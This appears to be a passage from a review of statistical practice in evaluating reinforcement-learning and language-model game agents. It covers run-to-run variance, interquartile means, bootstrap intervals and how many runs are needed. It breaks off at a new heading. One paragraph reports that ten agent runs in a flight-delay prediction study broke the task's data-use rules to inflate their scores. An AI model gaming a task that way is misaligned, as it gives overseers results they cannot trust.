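The same researchers then collected 192 training runs for each of two newer algorithms, SAC and TD3. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) used these runs and several artificial distributions to compare six statistical tests. To measure false positives, the researchers shifted two sets of scores to have the same centre, drew small samples and counted how often each test reported a difference. To measure power, they shifted one set up by a known amount and counted how often each test detected the difference.

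When the true gap was one SD and scores were normally distributed, Welch's test detected it in 12% of studies with three runs per algorithm, 27% with five, 55% with ten and 86% with twenty. In the real data, SAC led TD3 by 0.93 SDs. Colas and colleagues report that 10 to 15 runs are enough to detect this lead 80% of the time, which looks optimistic given their simulations. The sample-size formula in the previous section gives 19 runs.

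The tests differed more in their false positives than in their power:

- The bootstrap test reported far too many differences in small samples, and Colas and colleagues advise against it below 50 runs. With two runs per algorithm, it "detected" a gap of half an SD 30% of the time, but with five runs only 21% of the time. More data should never make a real gap harder to find, so many of those detections were luck.
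- The Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of scores, cannot reach the 5% threshold with three runs per algorithm. Six runs can fall into only 20 orders, so even when one algorithm wins every comparison, p is 0.1. The test also fails when one algorithm's scores are skewed and the other's are not, and more runs make this worse.
- Welch's t-test held up best. Its false-positive rate still rose to about 10% with some skewed distributions, so Colas and colleagues suggest a threshold of 1% in cases of doubt.

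### A hundred training runs per Atari game

The largest of these studies, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), examines Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an algorithm two to three hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. Scores are scaled so that 0 equals random play and 1 equals an average human. Papers usually averaged each game's scores over three or five training runs and reported the median of the 26 averages.

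Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game and tested each trained agent over 100 episodes. They then drew 100,000 random samples, matching the sample size in each original paper, and recomputed the median each time. The medians varied so much that several published figures were far too high or too low. The published order of DER and OTR may even be wrong.

The median was also biased. When each game's average comes from a few runs, chance affects which games fall in the middle, and these errors do not cancel out. For SPR, the newest of the algorithms, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03 points, while its lead over one of its rivals was 0.08 points. To find how many runs are needed to detect a real improvement, the researchers compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had artificially raised. Using medians, they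 needed about 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and about 100 to establish a 10% one.

Some of the published lead came from different scoring rules. The paper that introduced CURL, another of the five, reported the best of ten evaluations during training, while earlier papers reported the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's rule to DER, DER scored far above CURL, although CURL had beaten it in the published results. Picking the best of ten evaluations inflates the score through the winner's curse described in the previous section, here within a single training run.

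Results on other benchmarks had similar problems. On six simulated robot tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat. On the full Atari benchmark, which allows far more training, the confidence intervals of several supposedly better algorithms overlapped heavily with those of their predecessors. The published medians therefore could not support the claims by themselves, although overlap alone doesn't show that two algorithms are equally good.

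The Atari 100k experiments took 18,200 training runs and at least 2,400 days of computing on one graphics processor. Few research groups can do that much computing, so Agarwal and colleagues proposed three tools for studies with three to ten runs per game: bootstrap confidence intervals, performance profiles, and more robust summary measures such as the interquartile mean and the probability of improvement.

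### The interquartile mean

The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the scores from all runs on all games, discards the lowest 25% and the highest 25%, and averages the rest. In this invented example, an algorithm has four training runs on each of three games:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Game 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
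| Game 3 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 6.00 | 2.00 |

With 12 scores, the IQM drops the lowest three (0.00, 0.10 and 0.20) and the highest three (0.90, 1.10 and 6.00). The other six add up to 3.30, so the IQM is 0.55. The ordinary mean is 0.97, and the median of the three game averages is 0.65.

The mean depends heavily on one run. If the score of 6.00 had been 1.20, the mean would fall from 0.97 to 0.57, while the IQM would stay at 0.55. The median, in contrast, can be too insensitive to poor results. If the algorithm had scored zero in every run of Game 1, the median would still be 0.65, but the IQM would fall to 0.43.

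On Atari 100k, the interquartile mean (IQM) also needed fewer runs than the median. For SPR, the expected IQM with three runs differed from the expected IQM with 100 runs by only 0.006 points, while the expected median differed by 0.05 points.

In the example, all four scores from Game 3 are among the six discarded scores, so that game has no direct influence on the result. Because the IQM pools the games before trimming, it discards scores from hard and easy games as well as from unlucky and lucky runs.

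### Stratified bootstrap intervals

The IQM has no simple formula for its standard error, so Agarwal and colleagues estimate its uncertainty by resampling. For each game, a computer draws four scores at random, with replacement, from the algorithm's four scores on that game. It computes the IQM of the 12 drawn scores, repeats the procedure thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The method is "stratified" because it resamples each game separately, drawing as many scores as that game had runs.

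Colas and colleagues warned against using the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs when comparing algorithms on one task. Combining several games allows many more resamples. Four runs on one game allow only 35, while four runs on each of three games allow 35³, or 42,875. Agarwal and colleagues tested bootstrap confidence intervals against 200 runs of DER. With all 26 games combined, ten runs per game were enough for the intervals to contain the true value about as often as they should. For a single game, the bootstrap needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games even 30 were too few.

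Even with pooling across games, resampling gives intervals that are too narrow when each game has very few runs. It treats the observed scores as the whole population, which amounts to dividing by n instead of n − 1 when computing the variance. For an ordinary mean over three runs per game, the interval is 18% too narrow, however many games there are. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true value only about 89% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues also found that their intervals were too narrow with three runs.

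The interval also applies only to the games in the benchmark. Resampling the games as well as the runs gives an interval for how the algorithm would do on other games of the same kind. On the full Atari benchmark, these intervals were much wider.

### Performance profiles and probability of improvement

A performance profile is a curve that shows, for every possible score τ, the share of runs that scored above it:

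F(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / (total number of runs).

In the example, 92% of runs score above 0, 50% above 0.5, 17% above 1 and 8% above 2. A single run can move the curve by at most one-twelfth at any point, however extreme its score. If one algorithm's curve lies above another's everywhere, it is better at every level of performance. More often the curves cross, which a single number would not show. On the full Atari benchmark, for example, the algorithm IQN had more runs than Rainbow above twice the human score, but fewer above lower thresholds.

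The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of algorithm X beats a run of algorithm Y on the same game. To estimate it, we compare every run of X with every run of Y on each game, count ties as half a win, and average X's share of wins over the games. For example, if X scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a game and Y scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, X wins six of the nine pairs, or 67%.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how likely claimed improvements were to be real on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Many algorithms had only a 50–70% chance of beating the one they were claimed to improve on. One algorithm, UCB-DrAC, had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, which it was supposed to improve on.

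A probability of 60% means that X wins 60% of single comparisons, not that X is 60% likely to be the better algorithm. X can lose the other 40% even if it is certain to be better on average. The measure also ignores the size of the lead. If scores are normally distributed with equal SDs, 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.36 SDs between the means and 70% to a gap of 0.74 SDs. Detecting these gaps on one game would take about 125 and 29 runs per algorithm, respectively, by the formula in the previous section.

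### Rare runs that trimming discards

Critics of trimmed averages object that these averages may discard the important runs. If an algorithm's training runs behaved like the key-finding agent in the previous section, scoring 100 points one time in ten and 0 otherwise, its IQM on that game would be 0 even with unlimited runs, and it would rank below an algorithm that scores 1 every time. The IQM can also hide rare failures, since an algorithm that fails completely in one run out of five can have the same IQM as one that never fails.

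*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) gives the most detailed recent evidence that the usual summaries hide failures. Tanaka and Mahmood trained two common algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed. The confidence interval for the interquartile mean covered only a small part of the scores, as expected, since it measures uncertainty about an average. But even the range within one standard deviation of the mean did not include the failed runs.

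The mean and standard deviation can easily mislead when runs either succeed or fail. If 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is about 370, so the range within one standard deviation of the mean is roughly 190 to 930. The interquartile mean is 720. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile and plotting individual learning curves.

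Agarwal and colleagues suggest reporting other measures alongside the IQM. A performance profile includes every run, so it still shows the failures. They also suggest the average of the lowest 25% of scores, which is 0.10 in the example, and the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below a target such as human performance. With a target of 1, the example's gap is 0.46. They argue for trimming because rare outcomes make the ordinary mean unreliable when there are few runs, as they did for the key-finding agent.

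This is a good reason to use the IQM when comparing typical performance. But the IQM doesn't help a user who can do only one training run and needs to know how likely it is to fail. Profiles would show that risk, but Tanaka and Mahmood point out that a separate profile for each task and algorithm in their study would require more than a hundred plots. Estimating their own percentiles also takes many runs, since with five runs the 5th percentile is little more than the lowest score.

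### A thousand games with one trained agent

Playing a game takes much less computation than training an agent, so researchers can accurately estimate a trained agent's strength by having it play a thousand games. These games don't show how much another agent trained with the same algorithm would differ, because they all use the same trained network.

Suppose that agents trained with one algorithm win 34% of games on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between training runs. If researchers play 1,000 games with one agent, the standard error (SE) is 1.5 points for that agent's win rate but √(5² + 1.5²) = 5.2 points for the algorithm's average. Playing 10,000 games would reduce the SE for the algorithm's average only to 5.0 points. Splitting the original 1,000 games evenly among five separately trained agents would reduce it to 2.7 points.

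Variation between training runs and variation between games played by the same trained agent are both worth measuring. *Let's Play Again* (2019) studied how much the scores of single trained Atari agents vary, as well as the better-known variation between training seeds. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separated the effects of training seeds, maps and evaluation noise in a grid-world task. The size of each effect depended on the measure, and the variation in one common summary, the acquisition verdict, was mostly evaluation noise. More evaluation episodes would help in that case, but more training runs are needed when the agents themselves differ.

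Researchers often say "seeds" when they mean training runs, but repeating a run with the same seed does not guarantee the same result. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER 100 times, then repeated all 100 runs with the same seeds. The correlation between the two sets of scores was small, because calculations on graphics processors are not fully deterministic.

### Two thousand games and two seeds

Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, measured evaluation noise much more thoroughly than variation across training seeds. They built a fixed, rule-based expert for the card game Gin Rummy and used it to grade agents that had never trained against it. Their strongest agent won 34.2 ± 2.1% of 2,000 games. The ±2.1 points are the usual 95% interval for a win rate, and they explain that it covers evaluation noise for this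 agent, not the spread across training seeds.

The comparison of training algorithms used only two seeds per algorithm. TRPO agents won 22.5% of games against the expert and PPO agents won 15.0%, and TRPO was ahead with both seeds. If the algorithms were equally good, TRPO would still lead with both seeds in a quarter of such studies. The size of the gap is better evidence, but only if we know how much training runs vary, and two runs per algorithm tell us little about that.

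In another experiment in the paper, four PPO runs with identical settings won between 23.5% and 28.4% of games, which suggests an SD of roughly 2.4 points, including evaluation noise. With that SD, the difference between two averages, each over two runs, has an SE of 2.4 points. The 7.5-point gap is about three SEs, so TRPO's lead is probably real, at least for the short training used in the comparison. With only two seeds each, a three-point gap would have been very weak evidence of a difference.

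The headline score's second limitation is that it comes from the strongest agent found in a long search. Training sometimes made agents worse, so the researchers saved copies during training, called checkpoints, and kept whichever did best against the expert. They then tested that copy over 2,000 games, which gives a fair estimate of its strength if the games were new. However, someone who repeats the recipe should expect a somewhat lower score. Two related agents reached 34.0%, which is some evidence that the result was not a fluke.

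Across nine runs, the best checkpoint beat the last one by 2.5 points on average. Part of this difference may come from selection. If an agent's strength stayed constant at about 30% and researchers tested ten checkpoints over 600 games each, the best would beat the last by about 2.9 points on average by chance alone.

For comparisons with several seeds, Kelidari and colleagues report interquartile means (IQMs) with bootstrap intervals, following Agarwal and colleagues. They use only one game, so they cannot pool results across games. In the comparisons with only four seeds, the IQM is the average of the middle two results, and the bootstrap interval is likely to be too narrow. When two network designs both averaged 26% over four seeds, the researchers reported that they had found no difference, but did not claim that the designs were equally good.

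### Whether practice has improved

Researchers now seem more likely to report uncertainty, but many comparisons still have too few training runs. According to the review *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), it is now standard to report the mean and SD of 5 to 20 runs, although reproducibility remains a significant concern. This is a reviewer's impression rather than a count of papers, but 5 to 20 runs would still be an improvement on the three to five that were common on Atari 100k.

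The same problem arises with language models, which developers now also train with reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to such training, measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. With that much variation, detecting a five-point gain takes 16 runs per method, and detecting a two-point gain takes about 99. Many published gains are about two points, but according to the guide, almost nobody runs a hundred seeds. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) sets out a stricter design, in which the training seed is the unit of replication and test prompts count only as repeated measurements of one trained model.

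Scores still vary between runs with newer algorithms. Tanaka and Mahmood measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of 100 runs, as a share of the possible range of scores. On 21 robot tasks, this gap averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 12% for the more recent TD-MPC and 18% for its successor, TD-MPC2.

When the difference between two algorithms is large, one training run of each can be enough to rank them correctly. Tanaka and Mahmood also trained the Atari algorithm DQN and its successor Rainbow 100 times on each of five games. On a scale from 0 to 100, Rainbow's 5th percentile averaged 49 and DQN's 95th percentile averaged 28, so a single run of each would almost always rank Rainbow higher.

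## Experiments that rerun the same language-model agent

Training an algorithm again produces a new agent with new weights. Most people who test language-model agents use a finished model that somebody else trained, so they can repeat only the play itself. Several groups have done this while holding the model, the prompt and the task fixed. Scores varied widely between runs in some studies and almost not at all in others. Much of the difference comes from how many separate decisions or tasks each score averages.

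### Eight games, five times each

An early example is GAMA-Bench, a set of eight games from game theory in which ten copies of one model play each other. In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran each game five times with GPT-3.5 and scored each run from 0 to 100. The average score across the eight games was steady from run to run, at 45.9, 41.7, 47.1, 43.4 and 44.1, with a standard deviation (SD) of 2.1. Scores in one game, Battle Royale, varied more, at 20.0, 21.4, 46.7, 23.5 and 31.2, with an SD of 11.0.

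In Battle Royale, ten players take turns shooting until one is left, and each has a fixed hit rate between 35% and 80%. The score is the percentage of turns in which the shooter aims at the most accurate opponent. Nine players must be eliminated and the average hit rate is 57.5%, so a game lasts roughly 16 shots. If GPT-3.5 picked the right target 28.6% of the time, independently on each of 16 shots, the standard deviation (SD) of the score would be √(0.286 × 0.714 / 16), or 11.3 points. Luck over so few decisions is enough to explain the whole spread in scores. In a guessing game where the ten players make 20 choices each, the SD was 3.4.

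The same arithmetic explains why the average is steady. The variances of the eight games sum to 281, so the SD of their average is √281 / 8, or 2.1, which matches what Huang and colleagues observed. Battle Royale contributes 43% of the summed variance, and the Public Goods Game and the Pirate Game bring the share to 88%. Playing those three games four times per run and the other five once would cut the SD of the average from 2.1 to 1.2. Playing all eight four times would cut it to 1.0 but would take 32 games per run instead of 17.

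Huang and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 was consistent across runs in most games. The stronger models were not always so consistent. These are the overall scores of the three that came top:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.8 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 70.5 | 68.8 | 69.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 61.5 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 69.1 | 66.7 | 4.7 |
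| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9 | 65.8 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 62.3 | 65.9 | 3.3 |

GPT-4o ranked first after one run of each model, but it comes out ahead in only 7 of the 25 possible pairings of its runs with Gemini's. Llama comes out ahead of GPT-4o in 12 of their 25 pairings, so a single run of each would rank those two about as reliably as a coin toss. Even the five-run means don't settle which model is best, because Gemini's lead of 3.1 points has a standard error of 2.2.

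More than half of the variance in GPT-4o's game scores came from one game, El Farol Bar, where its five scores ranged from 41.7 to 95.0. In every round, each of ten copies of the model decides whether to visit a bar that is fun only if at most 60% of them go. Each game has 200 decisions, far more than Battle Royale, but they are not independent because the copies react to earlier rounds. An unlucky start can therefore presumably affect the rest of the game.

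### Ten reruns of a 34-game benchmark

*GameWorld*, the benchmark of 34 browser games, gives an agent 100 actions for each of 170 tasks and measures its progress towards a target. The researchers repeated the whole benchmark ten times with a small and a large version of the model Qwen3-VL. Each version played through two interfaces, one with mouse and keyboard and one with named game commands. Average progress was between 30.1% and 30.9% for all four pairings of model and interface, with SDs of 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points.

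Most individual games also gave similar results each time. Scores varied more in a few, including Wordle, the puzzle game Hextris and two obstacle-dodging games, Cubefield and World's Hardest Game 2. The scoring probably limits the variation, because when an agent dies, the game restarts and the agent keeps its best progress so far. An early mistake therefore uses up some of the agent's 100 actions but doesn't ruin its whole score.

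The reruns reversed the order of the two models. In the main results table, the larger model leads by 0.6 points with mouse and keyboard and by 0.2 points with game commands, but in the ten-run averages it trails by 0.5 and 0.6 points. The ten-run differences each have a standard error of about 0.4, so the reruns do not show that the smaller model is better either. The choice of measure matters at least as much as run-to-run variation. By success rate, which counts only completed tasks, the larger model leads by 1.1 points in both interfaces, and with mouse and keyboard that lead is 2.5 standard errors.

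The researchers reran only the Qwen models because of cost. If the leading agents vary by a similar amount, the difference between two single runs has an SD of up to 1.6 points. Gemini 3 Flash, first among the agents that use game commands, leads GPT-5.2 by 1.3 points, so their order is uncertain. Gemini's lead of about 11 points over the Qwen models is far too large to be due to chance.

### Test games, runs and targets

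Rerunning an agent does not by itself show where the variation arises. To find the source, *RevengeBench* measured variation at three levels. Its agents watch a hidden program play a game, test it against opponents they design, and write code meant to make the same moves. The score is a distance from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two programs always act alike.

The researchers ran Gemma 4 31B five times on each of 75 hidden programs, called targets, 15 in each of five games. Each target faced the same opponents in all five runs. The table gives three standard deviations (SDs), one across the 20 test games of the final round, one across runs on the same target, and one across the average scores of the 15 targets.

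| Game | Between test games | Between runs | Between targets | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 0.089 | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.85 |
| BattleSnake | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.150 | 0.81 |
| RoboCode | 0.067 | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.41 |
| RobotRumble | 0.116 | 0.179 | 0.118 | 0.19 |
| Halite | 0.115 | 0.206 | 0.104 | 0.07 |

The intraclass correlation, calculated from the agent's improvement over its starting code, estimates the share of variance that comes from differences between targets that persist across runs. If it were 1, the same targets would be easy or hard in every run. In Halite, a game about capturing territory, it is close to 0, so which targets look hard depends almost entirely on the run.

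More test games per run would barely help in Halite. The mean of 20 games with an SD of 0.115 has a standard error of 0.026, much smaller than the run-to-run SD of 0.206. The agent wrote good code in some runs and poor code in others, and more games with the same code cannot average out that difference. The same problem affects any language model that writes a program to play a game. Playing more games with one program, or with one trained network, only makes the estimate for that program or network more precise.

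Some of the variation comes from failures. In 14 of the 75 RoboCode runs, the tournament stopped early, and five Halite runs ended with a distance of at least 0.85. The researchers kept these runs because breaking its own code is a real weakness in an agent. Their standard deviations therefore combine occasional failures with ordinary variation, and the failure rate would be worth reporting separately.

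They conclude that single runs are enough to rank models in Poker and BattleSnake, but that the other three games need averages over several runs. Averaging is sound advice for those three games, but the data do not show that single runs are enough for Poker and BattleSnake. A high intraclass correlation means that one model's scores distinguish reliably between targets, but two models of similar strength could still swap ranks from run to run. Only Gemma had repeated runs, so the experiment could not test this.

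### Why scores vary at temperature 0

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its temperature setting controls how random each choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer, and one run should be enough.

In practice, repeated runs at temperature 0 still give different scores. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench coding tasks and ran half of their configurations at temperature 0. The scores of those configurations had SDs of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points across ten runs, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 at the temperatures that the models' developers recommend. Temperature 0 did not reduce the SD in any configuration. An SD estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the apparent increases may be chance, but a large reduction would have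 been visible.

The main cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits each of a model's huge sums into parts and adds them in parallel, and the split can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests it is handling. The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. Tools and timing in the agent's environment can add further variation.

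After one token differs, the model continues from a different text. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference between two runs was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. Both are very early in an attempt of about a thousand tokens or more. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, another model produced 93 identical tokens before writing "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put its correction in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

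Game agents that act over many turns should be at least as sensitive, since a different move also changes the position the agent faces next. The setting does not make a hosted language model deterministic, so a rerun may not reproduce the same game.

Lowering the temperature can also change how well the agent performs. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with the same harness. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 to reduce noise may therefore be testing a weaker agent than the one people will use.

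The totals in this experiment were steady, even though results on single tasks depended a lot on luck. With a different harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that in five attempts per task it would solve 52.9% of them at least once and 15.5% every time, so it would solve the other 37% in some attempts but not all. If all tasks were equally hard, it would solve 88% at least once and fewer than 1% every time. There must therefore be many tasks that this agent almost always solves or almost always fails. These tasks contribute little to the variation between runs, and averaging over 500 tasks reduces what remains to an SD of 1.5 points.

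### Fifty-two runs on a single task

Someone who wants to use an agent for one job does not benefit from averaging over 500 tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this case in *Identical Runs, Different Results* by giving agents a working program that predicts which flights will leave late and letting them run up to 40 experiments to improve it. They scored the resulting programs on a million flights that the agents had never seen. The score is the probability that a program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so guessing would score 0.5. The original program scored 0.7148.

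The main experiment combined three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two language models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Excluding runs that broke the task's rules, the six pairings' average scores lay between 0.7361 and 0.7456, a range of 0.0095. The standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was typically 0.0107, which is larger than that range. Sampling error in the final scoring was only about 0.0005, so almost all of the variation between runs reflects real differences between the programs the agents wrote.

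To see how often a small study would misrank two harnesses, the researchers compared pairs of harnesses on the same model, using every possible draw of three runs from each. The harness with the lower average over all its runs came out ahead in 28% to 44% of draws, depending on the pair. The misranking formula for normally distributed scores predicts almost exactly these figures. For the widest gap between two harnesses on one model, 0.0053, the difference between three-run averages has an SD of 0.0091, and the formula gives 28%. For the narrowest gap, 0.0015, it gives 44%. Even about 50 runs each do not establish which harness in the narrowest pair is weaker, because the gap is smaller than its standard error of 0.0023.

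Detecting the widest gap would take about 66 runs of each harness, and the comparisons that the researchers highlight would take between 39 and 113. An earlier stage of the project used six harnesses and, like many evaluations, three runs of each. For four of its six models, the gap between the best and worst harness was about as large as the typical gap between one harness's own best and worst runs, so six identical harnesses would have produced nearly the same results.

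The experiment detected a real improvement when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka replaced one of the models with a larger one from the same family. The average score rose by 0.0091, about seven standard errors. But a team that tried each model only once would still see the smaller one score higher 28% of the time. This would happen less often with pi (15%) than with OpenCode (35%) because the larger model helped pi much more.

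Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the rules on data use. Some trained on flights meant only for evaluation, and others used information from the whole batch of flights that they were supposed to predict one by one. The seven highest scores all came from these ten runs. Removing them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the range of the averages. In game benchmarks that report an agent's best score, a bug that gives the agent points could inflate the result in the same way.

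Running the agent three times still helps someone who needs a good program and does not care which harness is better in general. Keeping the best of the three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as switching to the larger model.

The SD of 0.0107 is specific to this task and can't be used to estimate the spread in chess or Catan. In *RevengeBench*, the run-to-run SD of a single model was seven times as large in Halite as in Poker. The relationship between the gap, the spread and the number of runs does carry over, and it closely matched the formula here with real agents and a continuous score.

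### Studies that found stable rankings

Other researchers have found little variation when rerunning agents. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, tested agents on 258 tasks that require them to read images and operate software for a simulated user. The SD across repeated full evaluations was below 1.3 percentage points. Success rates ranged from 11.6% to 48.8%, so one run is enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one over most of the results table.

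This does not conflict with the results on flight delays. If luck on different tasks is independent, averaging over 258 of them divides the SD by 16, so an SD of 1.3 points for the benchmark would correspond to about 21 points on a typical single task. The benchmark also includes agents whose scores are very far apart, whereas Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared close competitors. Where agents in *MM-ToolSandBox* are close, chance could still decide their order. Claude 4.5 Opus leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 48.8% to 48.1%, a gap that may be smaller than the SD.

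Ma and colleagues also report that the ranking of the agents stayed the same when they excluded tasks in which the simulated user had misbehaved. It changed only slightly when two other language models judged the results, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. These checks are good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one judge, but because they filter or rescore existing runs, they do not show how often a new set of runs would change it.

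Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, find that rankings are stable but that standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty. They analysed the mathematics contest AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks in real software. They start from the Rasch model, which predicts an agent's chance of success from two numbers, the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. Given those numbers, repeated attempts behave like tosses of a biased coin.

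Real results varied more than such coin tosses would, which statisticians call overdispersion. To allow for this, Buran and Čadek let the chance of success vary around the value that ability and difficulty predict. For instance, an agent may be unusually good at one kind of maze, which raises its chance of success on every attempt at that maze. The extended model fitted both benchmarks much better. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, also found that repeated attempts at one task were more alike than independent coin tosses would be.

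When attempts are alike, each new one adds less information. If any two attempts have a correlation of 0.3 beyond what the simpler model allows for, five attempts carry about as much information as 2.3 independent ones. An analysis that treats them as five independent attempts will produce intervals about a third too narrow. Accounting for the correlation may hardly change the estimated abilities, so the ranking can stay the same even though confidence in it should fall.

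The rankings may also be less stable than the correlation of at least 0.995 reported by Buran and Čadek suggests. That figure appears to compare the standard and extended analyses of the same results. A correlation over a whole table can also hide swaps between neighbouring agents, which matter to someone choosing between the top two. With 20 agents, three pairs of neighbours could swap places and the rank correlation would still be 0.995.

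### What more runs cannot reduce

Rerunning an agent averages out random variation between its runs, but every rerun uses the same tasks. If those tasks happen to suit one agent, a hundred reruns will confirm its lead on them without making that lead any more likely to hold on other tasks.

The formula from Zhou and colleagues' study of programming problems shows how much repetition can achieve. If b is the variance between tasks and w the variance between runs of the same task, then R runs of each of N tasks give a mean with a variance of

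(b + w/R) / N.

The *RevengeBench* measurements provide a worked case, if we treat the 15 targets in each game as a random sample of possible targets. For Poker, w is 0.028², or 0.0008. The SD between targets, 0.059, still contains some luck, because each target's average comes from only five runs. Subtracting that part gives b = 0.059² − 0.028²/5 = 0.0033. The same steps for Halite give w = 0.0424 and b = 0.0023. The formula then gives these standard errors for the agent's mean distance:

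| | 15 targets, 1 run each | 15 targets, 5 runs each | 15 targets, unlimited runs | 75 targets, 1 run each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Halite | 0.055 | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.024 |

In Poker, running each target five times reduces the standard error by only 8%, and further runs would barely reduce it more. In Halite, five runs per target halve it. But in both games, 75 runs give a more precise result when spread over 75 different targets than over 15 targets run five times each.

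In general, if an evaluator can do T runs in total, N equals T/R, and the variance becomes (R × b + w) / T. It is smallest when R is 1, however large w is. This assumes that a new task takes no more resources than another run of an old one, which is often true of games that generate their own maps but rarely true of tasks that people write by hand. Evaluators also need to repeat some tasks to measure w and to find out whether an agent is reliable on a given task.

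The SWE-bench results of Bjarnason and colleagues show the limit on a larger scale. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4%, with an SD of 1.5 points between runs. When used to estimate how the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind, a single run over 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.1 points. Ten runs reduce this to 1.6, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 1.5. For estimates of how the agent does on these 500 tasks alone, the between-task term b drops out of the formula, and ten runs reduce the standard error to 0.5.

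When researchers repeat a run, they keep the prompt fixed as well as the task. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the instructions for their games and then tested GPT-3.5 with five versions. In the Diner's Dilemma, where players share a restaurant bill, GPT-3.5's scores ranged from 0 to 57 across the versions, although five runs with the original wording had stayed between 0 and 6.5. Rerunning one prompt many times would have given a precise score for that prompt but would not have shown how much the wording matters.

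Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found a similar limit when they tested their agents' finished programs on flights from the following year. The programs kept only about a third of their improvement over the original code. The larger model's advantage shrank from 0.87 to 0.44 run-to-run standard deviations, and it was no longer clear that the larger model helped pi more than the other harnesses. The original comparison used more than 50 runs for almost every pairing, but in all of them the agents had tuned their programs to flights from the same two years.

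## How many runs published game benchmarks use

Most benchmarks exist to rank models, but few of their creators test whether luck could explain the ranking. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. The review was not limited to game benchmarks, and a benchmark without a test may still report standard deviations or intervals. Several game benchmarks from 2026 report these, but the unit they repeat ranges from a single match to a whole sequence of games, so their run counts are hard to compare.

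### Three sequences per game

Li and colleagues ran three sequences per game for *Learn2Play Bench*. Claude Opus 5.5's average peak score was 80.1, which is 3.9 points above GPT-6 Astra's. The SEs of 1.6 and 3.2 calculated earlier give an SE of 3.5 points for the difference. With three sequences each, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 15 points, so the data do not show which model is better. Both models clearly did better than GPT-5 Mini, which scored 34.0.

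The main table gives these scores without error figures. It also ranks models by improvement, measured as the average of the last two or three games in a sequence minus the average of the first two or three. Qwen 3.8 Max leads Astra by 25.2 to 23.8, but with so few sequences, a 1.4-point lead is weak evidence that Qwen learns more.

How the benchmark weights its games also affects precision. Each of the five difficult games counts three times as much as each of the other 15. If all the games were equally noisy, the weighted average over all 20 would be only as precise as a plain average over 15.

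Li and colleagues also report that the top human player's peak score, 84.3, was higher than any agent's. They picked the top humans by these same peak scores, so the scores tend to be too high because of the winner's curse. The top five humans averaged 75.1, below Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 was the best of eleven models, so its score is probably somewhat too high as well.

### Twelve appearances in each of ten board games

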